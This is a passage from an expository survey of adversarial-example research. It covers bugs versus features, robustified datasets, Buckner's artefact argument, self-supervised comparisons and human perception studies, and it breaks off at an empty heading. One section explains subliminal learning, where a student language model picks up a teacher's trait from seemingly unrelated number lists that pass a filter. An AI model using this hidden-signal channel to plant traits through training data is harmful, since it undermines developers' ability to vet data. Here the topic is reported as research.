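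Nakkiran also used these pictures in the fixed-shift version of the relabelling experiment. A network trained on them gave new pictures their true labels 2.5 per cent of the time and the shifted labels 75.9 per cent of the time. It had learned almost entirely from the visible content of its training pictures rather than from the perturbations.

Nakkiran also constructed a case where the cause is known. The task is to tell nearly black squares from nearly white ones, with a little random noise in the pixels. The two classes are so far apart that a simple classifier can separate them perfectly even if an adversary moves every pixel by 0.9, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. But one training label in ten is wrong. He trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these squares until it reproduced 99.9 per cent of the labels, including nearly all the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel then reversed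 its answer on almost every test square. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust. To fit the wrong labels, the network has to change its answer abruptly between very similar squares, which makes it fragile elsewhere too.

Engstrom and colleagues accept both results, which fit their concession that some adversarial examples are bugs. They call the squares "a neat real-world demonstration" that overfitting can cause such examples. Nakkiran concludes that the usual search finds features, but bugs are abundant for anyone who looks for them.

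### Measuring how many are bugs

In January 2026, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, tried to measure the proportions by scoring individual adversarial examples. They define a bug as an adversarial example that neither adds nor removes a feature that predicts labels in the data. Their main assumption is that networks with the same design and training data, but different random starting weights, learn nearly the same features. If a perturbation changes one of these features, the other networks should respond too.

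For each attacked network they trained four more in the same way and averaged the probabilities that these four assign to each label. Writing this average as *f̃*, they score an original picture *x* and its altered copy *x′* by

$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x)\,\|\,\tilde f(x')\big)}{\rho_{y,\,y'}} .$$

*JS* is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and greatest when no label has any probability in both. The denominator ρ is the average distance between two unaltered pictures labelled *y* and *y′*, where *y* is the original label and *y′* is the attacked network's new label. Dividing by ρ corrects for differences in confidence between networks. Suppose a real cat and a real dog are typically 0.8 apart for the four networks. If an altered cat that the attacked network labels a dog moves their average by only 0.04, its score is 0.05, and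 it is probably a bug. A score near 1 means that the other networks' outputs differ about as much between the original and its altered copy as between a cat and a dog.

The team checked this idea against two properties that a perturbation should have if it uses real features. One is generalisation, meaning that a network trained on the altered pictures, with their target labels, should do reasonably well on ordinary pictures. When the team replicated the relabelling experiment, ordinary perturbations gave 62.0 per cent accuracy with random labels and 33.4 per cent with shifted ones. With perturbations made by Nakkiran's method, accuracy was 11.3 and 7.8 per cent, around or below the 10 per cent expected from guessing.

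The other property is invariance. The networks were trained on pictures with random flips, crops, slight rotations and changes of colour, which encourages them to use features that survive such changes. Crawford and colleagues applied the same random changes to adversarial examples with a budget of 16/255. Ordinary examples kept their target label 95.1 per cent of the time. Non-transferring ones kept it only 3.9 per cent of the time, and in 85.7 per cent of cases the attacked network went back to the original picture's label. This is good evidence that the two groups work differently, and it does not depend on how other networks respond. But the test compares ordinary perturbations with ones designed not to transfer, so it is weaker evidence about pictures with intermediate scores.

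The team then scored the adversarial examples that an ordinary targeted search finds on CIFAR-10. The table gives the percentage that scored below 0.10 and are therefore likely bugs. It counts only perturbations that changed the network's label. A dash means the paper gives no figure for that budget.

| How the network was trained | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
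| Ordinary training | 64.3 | 39.6 | 14.5 | 0.2 | – | – |
| Sharpness-aware training | 27.8 | 16.2 | 3.8 | 0.2 | – | – |
| Ordinary training, robustified pictures | – | 40.3 | 30.9 | 9.6 | – | – |
| Adversarial training | – | – | 42.8 | 36.6 | 24.5 | 3.5 |

For an ordinary network, likely bugs are the majority at the smallest budget and rare by 8/255. On photographs of house numbers, their share similarly fell from 34.7 per cent at 3/255 to 1.2 per cent at 16/255. Crawford and colleagues conclude that exploiting a bug often takes a smaller change than altering a feature, and that the usual search tends to alter features once the budget is large enough.

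The exact proportions depend on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.01, the share at 1/255 falls from 64.3 to 23.1 per cent. At that budget the network still labelled two thirds of the pictures correctly, so the figure covers only the minority of attacks that worked. Some of these low scores may also come from real features. If the attacked network was already close to changing its answer, slightly weakening a real feature could be enough to change it, while the other networks barely respond.

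The table measures what the ordinary search method tends to find, so the low figures at larger budgets do not mean that bugs have become rare. At 8/255, where that search finds hardly any, Nakkiran found one for nearly every picture.

The results for sharpness-aware training are better evidence that bugs are a separate weakness. This method looks for weights that can change slightly without greatly increasing the loss. It cut the share of likely bugs at 1/255 by more than half, but the average Euclidean change needed to alter a feature was 0.38, the same as for ordinary training. Adversarial training raised that average to 1.61. It would be difficult to explain why sharpness-aware training removed many bugs without making the features more robust if both weaknesses had the same cause.

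### Why robustified pictures do not make networks as robust

Crawford and colleagues also reconsidered the robustified dataset of Ilyas and colleagues, whose pictures had been altered to remove non-robust features. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, an adversarially trained network classified 61.6 per cent of perturbed pictures correctly, while a network trained in the ordinary way on robustified pictures classified only 2.0 per cent correctly. Bugs might explain this gap, because removing non-robust features from the pictures would not prevent accidental flaws in a new network's weights.

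Judging by the scores, however, fewer than one in ten of the successful perturbations against the second network at 8/255 were likely bugs. Most altered features that the comparison networks, trained on the same robustified pictures, also used. Crawford and colleagues conclude that non-robust features had come back. As a check, they repeated the robustifying procedure with this second network in place of the adversarially trained one. The new pictures mostly looked like the starting pictures, as happens when an ordinary network guides the procedure.

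They suggest that a robust feature can consist of many smaller features that are useful but fragile. A picture that contains the robust feature then also contains the fragile ones, and ordinary training can use them. On this account, whether a network relies on robust features depends on how it processes the pictures as well as on what they contain, so editing the dataset alone cannot guarantee that it will.

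### Can networks trained alike share an error?

All of these proportions depend on treating agreement between networks as a sign of a real pattern, but networks can also agree because they were trained alike. The four comparison networks learned from the same 50,000 pictures as the attacked one, with the same design and training method. If some accidental feature of those pictures misled all five, the score would count it as a data feature, and adding more networks trained the same way would not reveal the error.

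The score can also fail in the opposite direction, because it measures whether a response is specific to one network, not whether it reflects a pattern in the data. One network might learn a faint pattern that predicts the label but that the other four miss. A perturbation that reversed this pattern would not transfer to them, so it would be scored as a bug.

Crawford and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They expect bugs and features to lie on a spectrum, and note that even a search aimed at bugs may change some features. They also say their assumption may fail for designs and datasets where repeated training gives very different results.

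In a stricter comparison, perturbations also transfer between networks trained on entirely separate sets of pictures, which an accident of one training set cannot easily explain. These networks may still share an error that comes from their design or from the method used to collect all the pictures, so accuracy on independently collected pictures is an important check. The relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues passed this check on CIFAR-10.1. No such check exists for a single adversarial example, which is what Crawford and colleagues wanted to classify.

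### Learning a trait from unrelated data

Experiments with language models show how much two networks' shared history can matter. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from data that appear unrelated to that trait. *Nature* published their paper in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the main experiment. One copy of a model, the teacher, is instructed to love a certain animal and then continues lists of numbers. A filter keeps only correctly formatted numbers. A second copy, the student, trains on 10,000 of the continued lists without seeing the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the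 teacher's. A control student trains on numbers from a teacher without that instruction.

The replication confirmed the effect in the models Qwen and Gemma but found almost none in a third, Ministral. The effect was sometimes very large. In a version with politicians, Qwen's control student named Donald Trump in 0.06 per cent of answers, while the student of a teacher that favoured him did so in 78 per cent. But Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from teachers that favoured those animals. The signal is also hard to detect in the numbers. A simple statistical classifier could barely separate the lists of a teacher that favoured pandas from control lists, scoring 0.53 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The trait passed on may also differ from the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a related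 trait can gain more than the teacher's own.

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different random weights, and their theory suggests why. In a simplified version, suppose that teacher and student start with the same weights, and that a little training changes the teacher's weights by Δ. Let *J* be the matrix that converts a small change in weights into a change in the model's outputs on the number task. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *J*Δ. If the student takes one small training step, of size η, to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The overlap between this move and the teacher's own change is

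$$\Delta^{\top}\big(\eta\, J^{\top} J\, \Delta\big) = \eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0 .$$

Training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers therefore moves its weights towards the teacher's, or at least not away from them, even though the numbers have nothing to do with animals. If the student starts from different weights, the same change Δ may have a different effect in its network, and the guarantee no longer holds.

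Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found further evidence that the signal is specific to a model. The instruction shifts the teacher's internal activations in a consistent direction, and the student learns a similar shift. When they removed this shift from the teacher as it produced the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the trait. Adding such a shift to a model usually helped it predict numbers that the same model had produced with the trait, but adding one to OLMo made it worse at predicting numbers from Qwen, a different model.

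However, Tang, Anand and Paulo showed in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (October 2026) that subliminal learning does not require a shared start. They used small Pythia models, whose starting weights and training data order they could vary separately. They counted the students that gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did, and measured how far each exceeded its own matched control.

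| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control (%) | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97 | 35.3 |
| Starting weights only | 47 | 6.0 |
| Data order only | 16 | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19 | 0.8 |

All four results are well above chance, but the effect is far stronger when teacher and student are the same model. There was also weak transfer between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures. Among OLMo models, sharing only the starting weights produced no more transfer than sharing only the training text, so the importance of the starting weights seems to vary between model families. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the students worse at ordinary language.

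Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it when they trained a small add-on to the model, a method called LoRA, but not when they adjusted all the weights. Tang and colleagues did obtain the effect in Pythia by adjusting all the weights, so LoRA is not always necessary. In Nief and colleagues' experiments, the effect also depended on the surrounding text. At one setting, a Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers with the standard opening instruction from training, and in 12.9 per cent without it.

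Part of the signal in Pythia was how often each number came first in the teacher's lists. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only those frequencies. The draws kept 40 to 92 per cent of the effect when teacher and student were the same model, but only 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo. Cloud and colleagues had found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect in a larger model.

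The image networks compared in the experiments of Nakkiran and of Crawford and colleagues began from different random weights, so a shared start cannot explain their agreement. But the weak transfer between independent language models makes it harder to infer a real pattern in the world from agreement alone. A separately trained student can learn from a pattern in the number lists even though that pattern reflects only what one teacher was told to prefer. Researchers can check whether a student trained on photographs gets new pictures right, but they have no such check for the number lists, because no list has a correct favourite animal.

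## The view that the patterns are artefacts of processing

A pattern that several networks can learn, like the one in the number lists, need not be a fact about the things the data describe. In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that some non-robust features, which are patterns of this kind, may be artefacts. Artefacts are systematic, repeatable patterns that arise when an instrument interacts with the world, and here the instrument is the network, including its design and training method. Buckner observes that critics of neural networks tend to dismiss non-robust features as random noise, while defenders regard them as real patterns in the data.

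### Patterns that both inform and mislead

Buckner's simplest example is the Doppler effect. Suppose a train sounds a 400-hertz horn as it passes a platform at 30 metres per second. If sound travels at 340 metres per second, someone on the platform hears about 439 hertz as the train approaches and 368 as it leaves. A listener who had never heard of the effect might conclude that the horn itself changed pitch, which would be wrong. But a listener who knows the cause can use the two pitches, *f*₁ and *f*₂, and the speed of sound, *c*, to work out the speed of the train:

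$$v = c\,\frac{f_1 - f_2}{f_1 + f_2} = 340 \times \frac{439 - 368}{439 + 368} \approx 30 .$$

Weather forecasters use the same effect to estimate how fast something is approaching.

The Gibbs overshoot is closer to what happens in a network, because it comes from a way of processing signals. A Fourier series represents a signal as a sum of smooth waves. For a signal that keeps jumping between −1 and +1, the sum of the first *N* waves is

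$$S_N(x) = \frac{4}{\pi} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{\sin\big((2k-1)x\big)}{2k-1} .$$

Just after each upward jump, this sum rises above +1 before it settles. Its peak is about 1.18 whether the sum has five waves or 125. Adding waves only moves the peak closer to the jump, from a tenth of the way along the flat stretch to one 250th. The peak is a good guide to where the signal jumps, but it is about 18 per cent higher than the signal itself.

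Buckner thinks it is possible, and perhaps likely, that the last layers of a deep network contain artefacts that predict labels in a similar way. He points out that networks that generate pictures are known to produce artefacts. Early versions left faint checkerboard patterns in their pictures. Researchers traced these to the step size of an operation that enlarges the picture, and reduced them by enlarging it differently. Because the checkerboards appeared in pictures that networks made, they are only indirect evidence about the patterns that classifiers respond to.

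An earlier version of the paper, *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020), has an example that bears more directly on the case for real patterns. Buckner recalls that when he lived in Germany, he had visual migraines only while cycling through one forest, probably because sunlight flickered through the trees. Each time, a jagged blind spot spread across his vision. It predicted perfectly that he was in that forest, but nobody would call it a feature of the forest. Ilyas and colleagues argue that non-robust features are real because networks that learn them do well on new pictures, but Buckner's blind spot would also have predicted his location correctly on every new ride.

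Buckner suggests intervention as a better test. Migraine medicine would remove the blind spot without changing the forest. If changing a pattern also changes other things in the world, the pattern is unlikely to be a mere artefact, although he allows that some sciences may have to use a weaker test. Editing a photograph of a cat doesn't change the cat, so with photographs the test would have to run in the other direction. An experimenter could change the animal, the lighting or the camera, and see which of these changes affect the faint pattern.

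### Why the label can depend on the purpose

Buckner admits that "artefact" is hard to define. If it means anything that arises from an interaction between the world and a way of processing it, the definition is too broad, because it would include human colour vision. The same wavelength can look blue or gold depending on what the brain assumes about the lighting, as happened with a photograph of a dress that divided people online.

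A narrower definition counts only unwanted patterns that processing introduces, but whether a pattern is unwanted depends on the purpose. Buckner imagines applying a Fourier series to the electrical signal from a heart. The Gibbs overshoot marks sudden changes, so it could help someone studying the rhythm to separate the phases of a beat, but it could lead to a serious mistake if someone used the signal's voltage to calibrate a pacemaker. Similarly, photographers usually try to avoid lens flares, but J.J. Abrams wanted them in his first *Star Trek* film, so Buckner does not regard them as artefacts there.

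These examples combine two questions, where a pattern comes from and whether anyone should use it, and only the answer to the second depends on the purpose. The overshoot has the same cause in both uses of the heart signal, and a viewer who mistook a lens flare for a ray gun would be wrong whatever Abrams wanted. A faint pattern that improves accuracy might be welcome in software that sorts holiday photographs and dangerous in a system that people have reason to attack, but this difference would not show whether the pattern came from the animals or from the network.

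### Grue and the sense of similarity

Buckner connects the dispute to a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman called the new riddle of induction. Every emerald examined so far is green. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future time *t*, or blue after it. Those emeralds are therefore also grue, so the same observations fit both "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue". But the second claim implies that emeralds will be blue after *t*, and everyone expects the first to be right. Goodman asked what justifies this expectation.

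Goodman rejected the objection that "grue" is artificial because its definition mentions a time. He replied that whether a word's definition mentions a time depends on which words one starts with. Let "bleen" mean blue before *t* or green after it. Someone who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue before *t* and bleen afterwards, so for that person the definition of "green" would mention a time. Goodman concluded that we prefer "green" only because it is entrenched in the way we classify things, which might be a historical accident.

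W. V. Quine explained the preference by natural selection. Our ancestors survived partly because they noticed similarities that were reliable guides to the world, and selection fitted our sense of similarity to those, so we have some reason to trust it. Buckner considers the features that an adversarial perturbation alters unnatural in Quine's sense, because the perturbation changes a network's answer but not a person's.

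But senses of similarity other than the one evolution gave us may also be useful. Quine himself expected mature sciences to gradually discard the everyday notion and keep whatever features led to the most successful theories. Buckner asks whether neural networks could give science a starting point free of the limits of human evolution. Our ancestors faced little evolutionary pressure to solve problems such as how a protein folds. AlphaFold, a neural network for this problem, did better than the leading conventional models on 40 of 43 proteins in its first competition. Buckner speculates that such networks succeed by finding complex patterns spread along the whole protein, which may resemble non-robust features. Explanations based on these patterns might never give people a feeling of understanding, but they could still be precise, accurate and well connected to other theories.

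In a later article, *Comparative Bias in the Science of Machine Behaviour*, Buckner (2021) argues that it would be anthropocentric to reject such features merely because people cannot grasp them. He adds that a network's answers on adversarial examples may not be mistakes. The first claim is easier to defend than the second. A barometer needle predicts storms, but pushing it to "storm" by hand does not make the forecast correct. Similarly, a perturbation might add to a photograph of a panda a pattern that accompanies gibbons in ordinary photographs, but "gibbon" would still be the wrong answer. Buckner's second claim is more plausible for artificially generated pictures, because there is often no fact about what they depict.

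HLRS's *The strangest error*, a post from a computing centre in Stuttgart, argues that if Goodman's riddle has no solution, there will be no theory of artefacts in machine learning, which is the theory Buckner wants. But researchers explained the checkerboard patterns without solving the riddle, by working out which operation produced them. This kind of explanation relies on induction, as all experimental science does, and engineers do not first have to justify their preference for "green". The objection is more serious for a general rule that would sort every feature into real or artificial in advance. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's new riddle of induction*, argues that the riddle has a solution, based partly on the concept of complexity, which would remove the objection's premise.

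### A fourth kind of colour receptor

Most people have three kinds of colour-detecting cell in the eye. Many animals and a few people have four, which lets them see strong contrasts between surfaces that look the same to everyone else. A male bird's plumage that looks drab to a person might look striking to a female of his species. Buckner says the extra colours are real patterns in the plumage, even though most people cannot see them. A biologist who ignored them might not understand why the mating display works.

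The comparison shows that a pattern can be real even if people cannot see it. It is less helpful for deciding whether a particular non-robust feature is real, because the evidence is so different. A biologist can identify the extra receptor, find out which wavelengths it responds to, and measure the light from the feathers with an instrument that has nothing to do with birds, and all three kinds of evidence agree. Nearly all the evidence for non-robust features comes from training networks and measuring how well they perform.

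Non-robust features have a physical basis of a kind, since they are calculated from recorded pixel values and anyone with the network can repeat the calculation. Researchers usually do not know what put the pattern in the picture. It might come from the texture of fur, or from the cameras or file compression that photographers of cats happened to use. Either kind of pattern could predict the label on new photographs from similar sources, but only the one from fur would be a fact about cats. The bird's plumage raises no such doubt, because the biologist can measure the feathers directly.

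People also miss the two kinds of difference for separate reasons. People without the fourth receptor never receive the information that distinguishes the two surfaces. With an adversarial example, the changes to the pixels reach the eye, at least when the screen and the viewer's eyesight are good enough, but people may not notice them because of how the brain processes them.

### Two ways to build a non-robust feature

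Buckner wants researchers to classify non-robust features and find out which conditions produce each kind. He takes two kinds from Goh, who studied them in a simple setting, telling trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10. Goh considered only linear features, which multiply each pixel value by a weight and add up the results. If *a* is the list of weights, the agreement of such a feature with the label under the worst perturbation of size ε is

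$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \;-\; \varepsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma} .$$

The first term is the feature's ordinary usefulness, and the second is the most an adversary can subtract from it. The numerator ‖*a*‖_* measures how far a well-aimed perturbation can move the weighted sum, and ‖*a*‖_Σ measures how much the sum varies across ordinary pictures. A feature is therefore fragile if a small perturbation can move its value further than it normally varies.

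Goh first broke the pictures down into their main directions of variation and treated each direction as a feature. The fine-grained features were less useful and less robust than the others, and no feature stood out as useful but fragile. He then found two ways to combine these simple features into ones that were useful but fragile.

An ensemble adds up many weak, fragile features. Suppose 100 uncorrelated features each have an agreement of only 0.08 with the label, and an adversary can shift each by 1. If their weights point in perpendicular directions, adding the features and rescaling the total gives an agreement of 0.08 × √100 = 0.8. Under the Euclidean norm, the adversary can still shift the total by only 1, so the worst-case agreement is −0.2 and the ensemble is useful but not robust. With a smaller budget that allows a shift of only 0.5, the worst-case agreement would be 0.3, and the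 ensemble would be robust. Buckner describes ensembles as robust, contrary to Goh, but either is possible, depending on the budget.

Goh criticised the definition of non-robust features using a containment, which mixes a good feature with a useless, fragile one. Suppose the good feature has an agreement of 0.8 and an adversary can shift it by 0.1, while the useless one has an agreement of 0 and an adversary can shift it by 2. If they are uncorrelated and we combine them with weights of 0.8 and 0.6, the mixture has an agreement of 0.64. An adversary can shift it by about 1.2, so its worst-case agreement is about −0.56. Without the useless feature, ordinary agreement would rise to 0.8 and worst-case agreement to 0.7.

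Buckner compares containments to "grue" because both seem to join things that have no reason to go together. Scientists would lose nothing by replacing a containment with the useful feature inside it. An ensemble can't be replaced this way because each of its parts is nearly useless alone, and Buckner thinks scientists in mature fields might want to keep it. He suggests we might call it a texture if we could recognise it.

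The comparison with "grue" is limited, because the available data can expose a containment (the good feature alone predicts the labels better), whereas no observation before *t* can count against "grue". Goh's distinction also probably cannot identify artefacts, since it concerns how a feature is put together, not where it came from. An ensemble could still arise from the way a network processes pictures. As Engstrom and colleagues argue, the fixed-shift experiment rules out containments as the explanation of its results. That excludes one kind of suspect feature, but it does not establish that the remaining features are real.

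### Do the patterns recur under other methods?

Buckner also proposes a test borrowed from sociology, where researchers often have several methods and cannot fully trust any of them. If very different methods lead to the same answer, that answer is less likely to be an artefact of one of them. To apply the test to networks, researchers would train them in many different ways on the same data and check whether the same features appear. Networks that differ only in their random starting weights would not be different enough. Buckner notes that researchers who do not know what produces a feature will not know which part of the method to vary.

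*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of this kind, though not as a test of Buckner's proposal. It compares supervised training, in which a network learns from labelled pictures, with three methods that use no labels. In contrastive learning, a network learns to give similar internal descriptions to two altered versions of the same picture. In masked image modelling, it learns to fill in missing parts of a picture. In diffusion modelling, it learns to remove noise added to a picture.

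They made a robust and a non-robust dataset from each of two picture collections, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. For the robust dataset, they followed Ilyas and colleagues' procedure for making robustified pictures. For the non-robust dataset, they used an ordinary supervised network in that procedure, as Ilyas and colleagues had for their control pictures, and limited each change to a Euclidean norm of 0.5. Each of these pictures still looked like the random picture it started from but had the label of another.

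They then trained networks on each dataset by all four methods. To find out what the networks had learned, they trained a simple linear classifier on each network's internal activations, using the labels of the special dataset, and tested it on ordinary pictures. They divided its accuracy by the accuracy that the same method achieved after training on ordinary pictures, so a score of 1 means that the special dataset worked just as well. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* gives these scores:

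| Training method | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-10, non-robust | Tiny-ImageNet, robust | Tiny-ImageNet, non-robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.880 | 0.914 | 0.880 | 0.645 |
| Contrastive | 0.791 | 0.433 | 0.775 | 0.074 |
| Masked image modelling | 0.896 | 0.307 | 0.691 | 0.134 |
| Diffusion | 0.831 | 0.512 | 0.861 | 0.141 |

Robust features were useful under every method. Non-robust features worked well under supervised training but much less well under the others, especially on Tiny-ImageNet. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning. They compare these features to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that an attacker adds to training pictures of one class so that the network learns to give that label whenever the mark appears. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self Supervised Learning in Vision* (Cagatan, 2025) cites their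 findings as a difficulty for the theory of Ilyas and colleagues outside supervised learning.

Transfer followed a similar pattern. Adversarial examples computed on one supervised network fooled supervised networks of other designs, but rarely fooled networks trained by a different method, even when the design was the same. But the separation is not complete. One contrastive network classified 78.5 per cent of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. An attack on its contrastive objective reduced this only to 70.3 per cent, while a direct attack on its classifications reduced it to 0.8 per cent. But when Li and colleagues simplified the first attack so that it only pushed the network's description of the altered picture away from that of the original, accuracy fell to 33.2 per cent.

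Someone who believes the features are real could reply that a feature with a low score can still be useful. If the contrastive networks had a baseline near 78.5 per cent, a score of 0.433 on CIFAR-10 corresponds to about 34 per cent accuracy, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. However, faint traces of visible features could account for some of that accuracy, as Goh found for the random-label experiment, which weakens the reply.

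A better reply is that training without labels may not require a network to learn these patterns. In the non-robust dataset, a picture might look like a bird but have the label "cat", with only a faint pattern connecting it to cats. Supervised training rewards a network for finding that pattern. Without labels, a network can do its task using the visible bird, so it may never learn the pattern, and the linear classifier cannot use what the network has not learned. The low scores would then show that these methods miss the pattern, which could still be present in ordinary photographs of cats.

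Li and colleagues define a truly useful feature as one that works under every method they consider, which is much more than Ilyas and colleagues claimed. By a similar standard, the extra colours in a bird's plumage would not be real, because an eye with three kinds of receptor cannot use them. Buckner's test avoids this problem. He argues that a feature is less likely to be an artefact if it recurs under many methods, which does not imply that a feature found by only one method must be an artefact.

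But the lack of a reward for finding the pattern cannot explain all of the results. Li and colleagues also started from random noise, which contains no visible bird that a network could use instead of the pattern. They changed the noise slightly until a contrastive network's description of it resembled that of a real photograph, then gave it the photograph's label. Contrastive training on this dataset reached 60.0 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, while supervised training reached only 18.7 per cent, even though it used the labels throughout. The result was much less clear when the experiment was repeated with masked image modelling, which reached 22.2 per cent, compared with 21.7 per cent for contrastive learning.

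The contrastive result fits Buckner's description of an artefact, since the pattern seems to depend on the training method as well as the pictures. The result is also consistent with different methods picking out different real patterns, much as eyes with different receptors do. Comparing more methods would not settle which explanation is right unless researchers also found out what in the photographs produces each pattern.

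## The view that people respond to the same patterns

People do not learn to see by any of the training methods that Li and colleagues compared, so a pattern that influences both people and a network is less likely to be an artefact of how engineers train networks. Such a pattern is also weaker evidence that the network has categories of its own. Some researchers suspect that people do respond to adversarial perturbations, but that under normal viewing an obvious object, such as a panda, outweighs the faint evidence for anything else. Their experiments reduce the obvious object's influence, either by showing the picture very briefly or by asking a question that recognising the object does not help to answer.

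### Pictures shown for a fraction of a second

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues showed 38 people photographs for 63 milliseconds each, or 71 in some sessions. After each photograph, they showed ten high-contrast patterns for 20 milliseconds each to limit further processing of the picture. People then had a little over two seconds to press one of two buttons, choosing between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage, depending on the session. Guessing would be right half the time.

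The perturbations were designed to fool ten networks at once, because a perturbation that fools many networks is more likely to fool another system too. A layer in front of each network blurred the picture roughly as the eye does away from the centre of gaze, so the perturbations could not depend on detail that the eye loses. No pixel value could change by more than 32 levels out of 255. People could notice a change of this size, but with unlimited time they generally still saw the original class.

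As a control, Elsayed and colleagues turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the picture. The flipped perturbations kept their strength and texture but no longer lined up with the picture, and they changed the answers of two further networks on fewer than 1.5 per cent of pictures. People made more mistakes with the upright perturbations than with the flipped ones. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, put the average increase at 4 to 9 percentage points. The effect size (Cohen's *d*) was 0.66, so the difference was about two thirds of the typical spread in error rates.

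People may make more mistakes because a perturbation makes a picture harder to recognise, so a higher error rate does not prove that they saw the target class. The upright perturbation might, for example, obscure the parts of a cat that distinguish it from a dog. When Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog test without a time limit, the error rate was still higher with upright perturbations (13.5 per cent) than with the control (8.9 per cent). They accept that obscured detail could explain some of the original effect.

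Another part of the original experiment largely avoids this problem, because neither answer offered was correct. For example, people might see an aeroplane, perturbed towards "dog" with a budget of 40, and have to choose between cat and dog. Damage to the picture alone should not favour either answer, but people chose the target class more than half the time for all three pairs of classes. This is good evidence that the perturbations pushed people towards the target class, although changes of 40 levels are far more visible than those in the panda picture.

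### Unlimited time and smaller changes

Veerabadran and colleagues then tested much smaller changes, with budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels. They showed people two altered copies of the same picture side by side and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. The original might be a vase of flowers, so the visible object gave no reason to prefer either copy. The copies stayed on screen until the person chose one. Three such experiments had 389, 396 and 389 participants, all recruited online, and chance was again 50 per cent. In their summary of the work, *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, Elsayed and Mozer (2024) report that people typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily.

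The three experiments had different weaknesses:

- In one, the original really did show the class in question. One copy of a cat was perturbed to look more like a cat to the networks, and the other to look less like one. People might have preferred the first simply because it was sharper.
- In another, one copy of a different object had a perturbation towards "cat" and the other had the same perturbation reversed left to right. The first copy looked more distorted, but a further test indicated that people were not choosing on that basis.
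- In the last, the two copies had perturbations towards different wrong classes, such as "cat" and "truck". The experimenters asked about cats in some blocks of trials and about trucks in others. A preference for sharper or noisier pictures would favour the same copy whatever the question, but people's choices depended on which class the question named.

On average, people favoured the same copy as the networks by 3 to 5 percentage points in the experiment with real cats and by 5 to 7 points in the other two. The bias was still reliable at a perturbation budget of 2, with Cohen's *d* of about 0.2 in each experiment. At this budget, in the experiment with two wrong classes, people followed the perturbation on 52 per cent of trials, while a network that had not been used to make the perturbations followed it on 85.3 per cent.

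A bias of two percentage points is visible only in averages over many people. Each person made 96 choices that counted, so guessing alone would typically put an individual's score about five points above or below 50 per cent. The average also doesn't show whether everyone was slightly influenced or a few people were influenced more strongly.

People rarely gave the wrong class when naming a single altered picture, even at a budget of 16. They could therefore judge one vase more cat-like than another without seeing a cat in either. But they could choose the same copy more often than chance only if their visual systems registered some difference between the two. By the forced-choice standard, then, changes of two levels are at least slightly detectable, even if people feel that they are guessing. The panda picture was altered by only about one level, below the range tested here.

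### What people and networks might share

One possible explanation is that the networks resemble the brain. Convolutional networks, the most common kind in earlier work, apply the same small filters across a picture, a design inspired by the visual cortex. Veerabadran and colleagues compared them with self-attention networks, which let distant parts of a picture influence one another directly and were first designed for language. Perturbations from both kinds biased people in the predicted direction. This happened on 51.5 per cent of trials for the convolutional networks and 52.5 per cent for the self-attention networks, a difference that was not statistically reliable.

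The difference was clearer when 396 people directly compared copies made with each kind of network at a budget of 16. They judged the copy from the self-attention networks to be more like the target class on about 60 to 63 per cent of trials. The resemblance between convolutional networks and the visual cortex therefore cannot be the main reason people and networks respond alike.

Veerabadran and colleagues instead think the explanation is that people and networks are both sensitive to higher-order statistics of natural images. These are regularities that involve many pixels together, such as how an edge continues across a picture, unlike average brightness or contrast. In support, they found that perturbations from the self-attention networks contained more edges, and that people tended to prefer the copy whose perturbation had stronger edges.

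The evidence for this explanation is indirect. The two kinds of network were also trained on the same pictures and labels for the same task, classification, and any of these could have contributed to the result. The edges are more specific evidence, but their correlation with people's choices was only 0.16. Across individual pictures, people's bias correlated at 0.13 to 0.29 with that of a network not used to make the perturbations. Random variation in people's choices would lower these correlations, so they may understate the agreement. Even so, the experiments do not establish that the statistics people respond to are the ones that most influence the networks.

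### Guessing the machine's label

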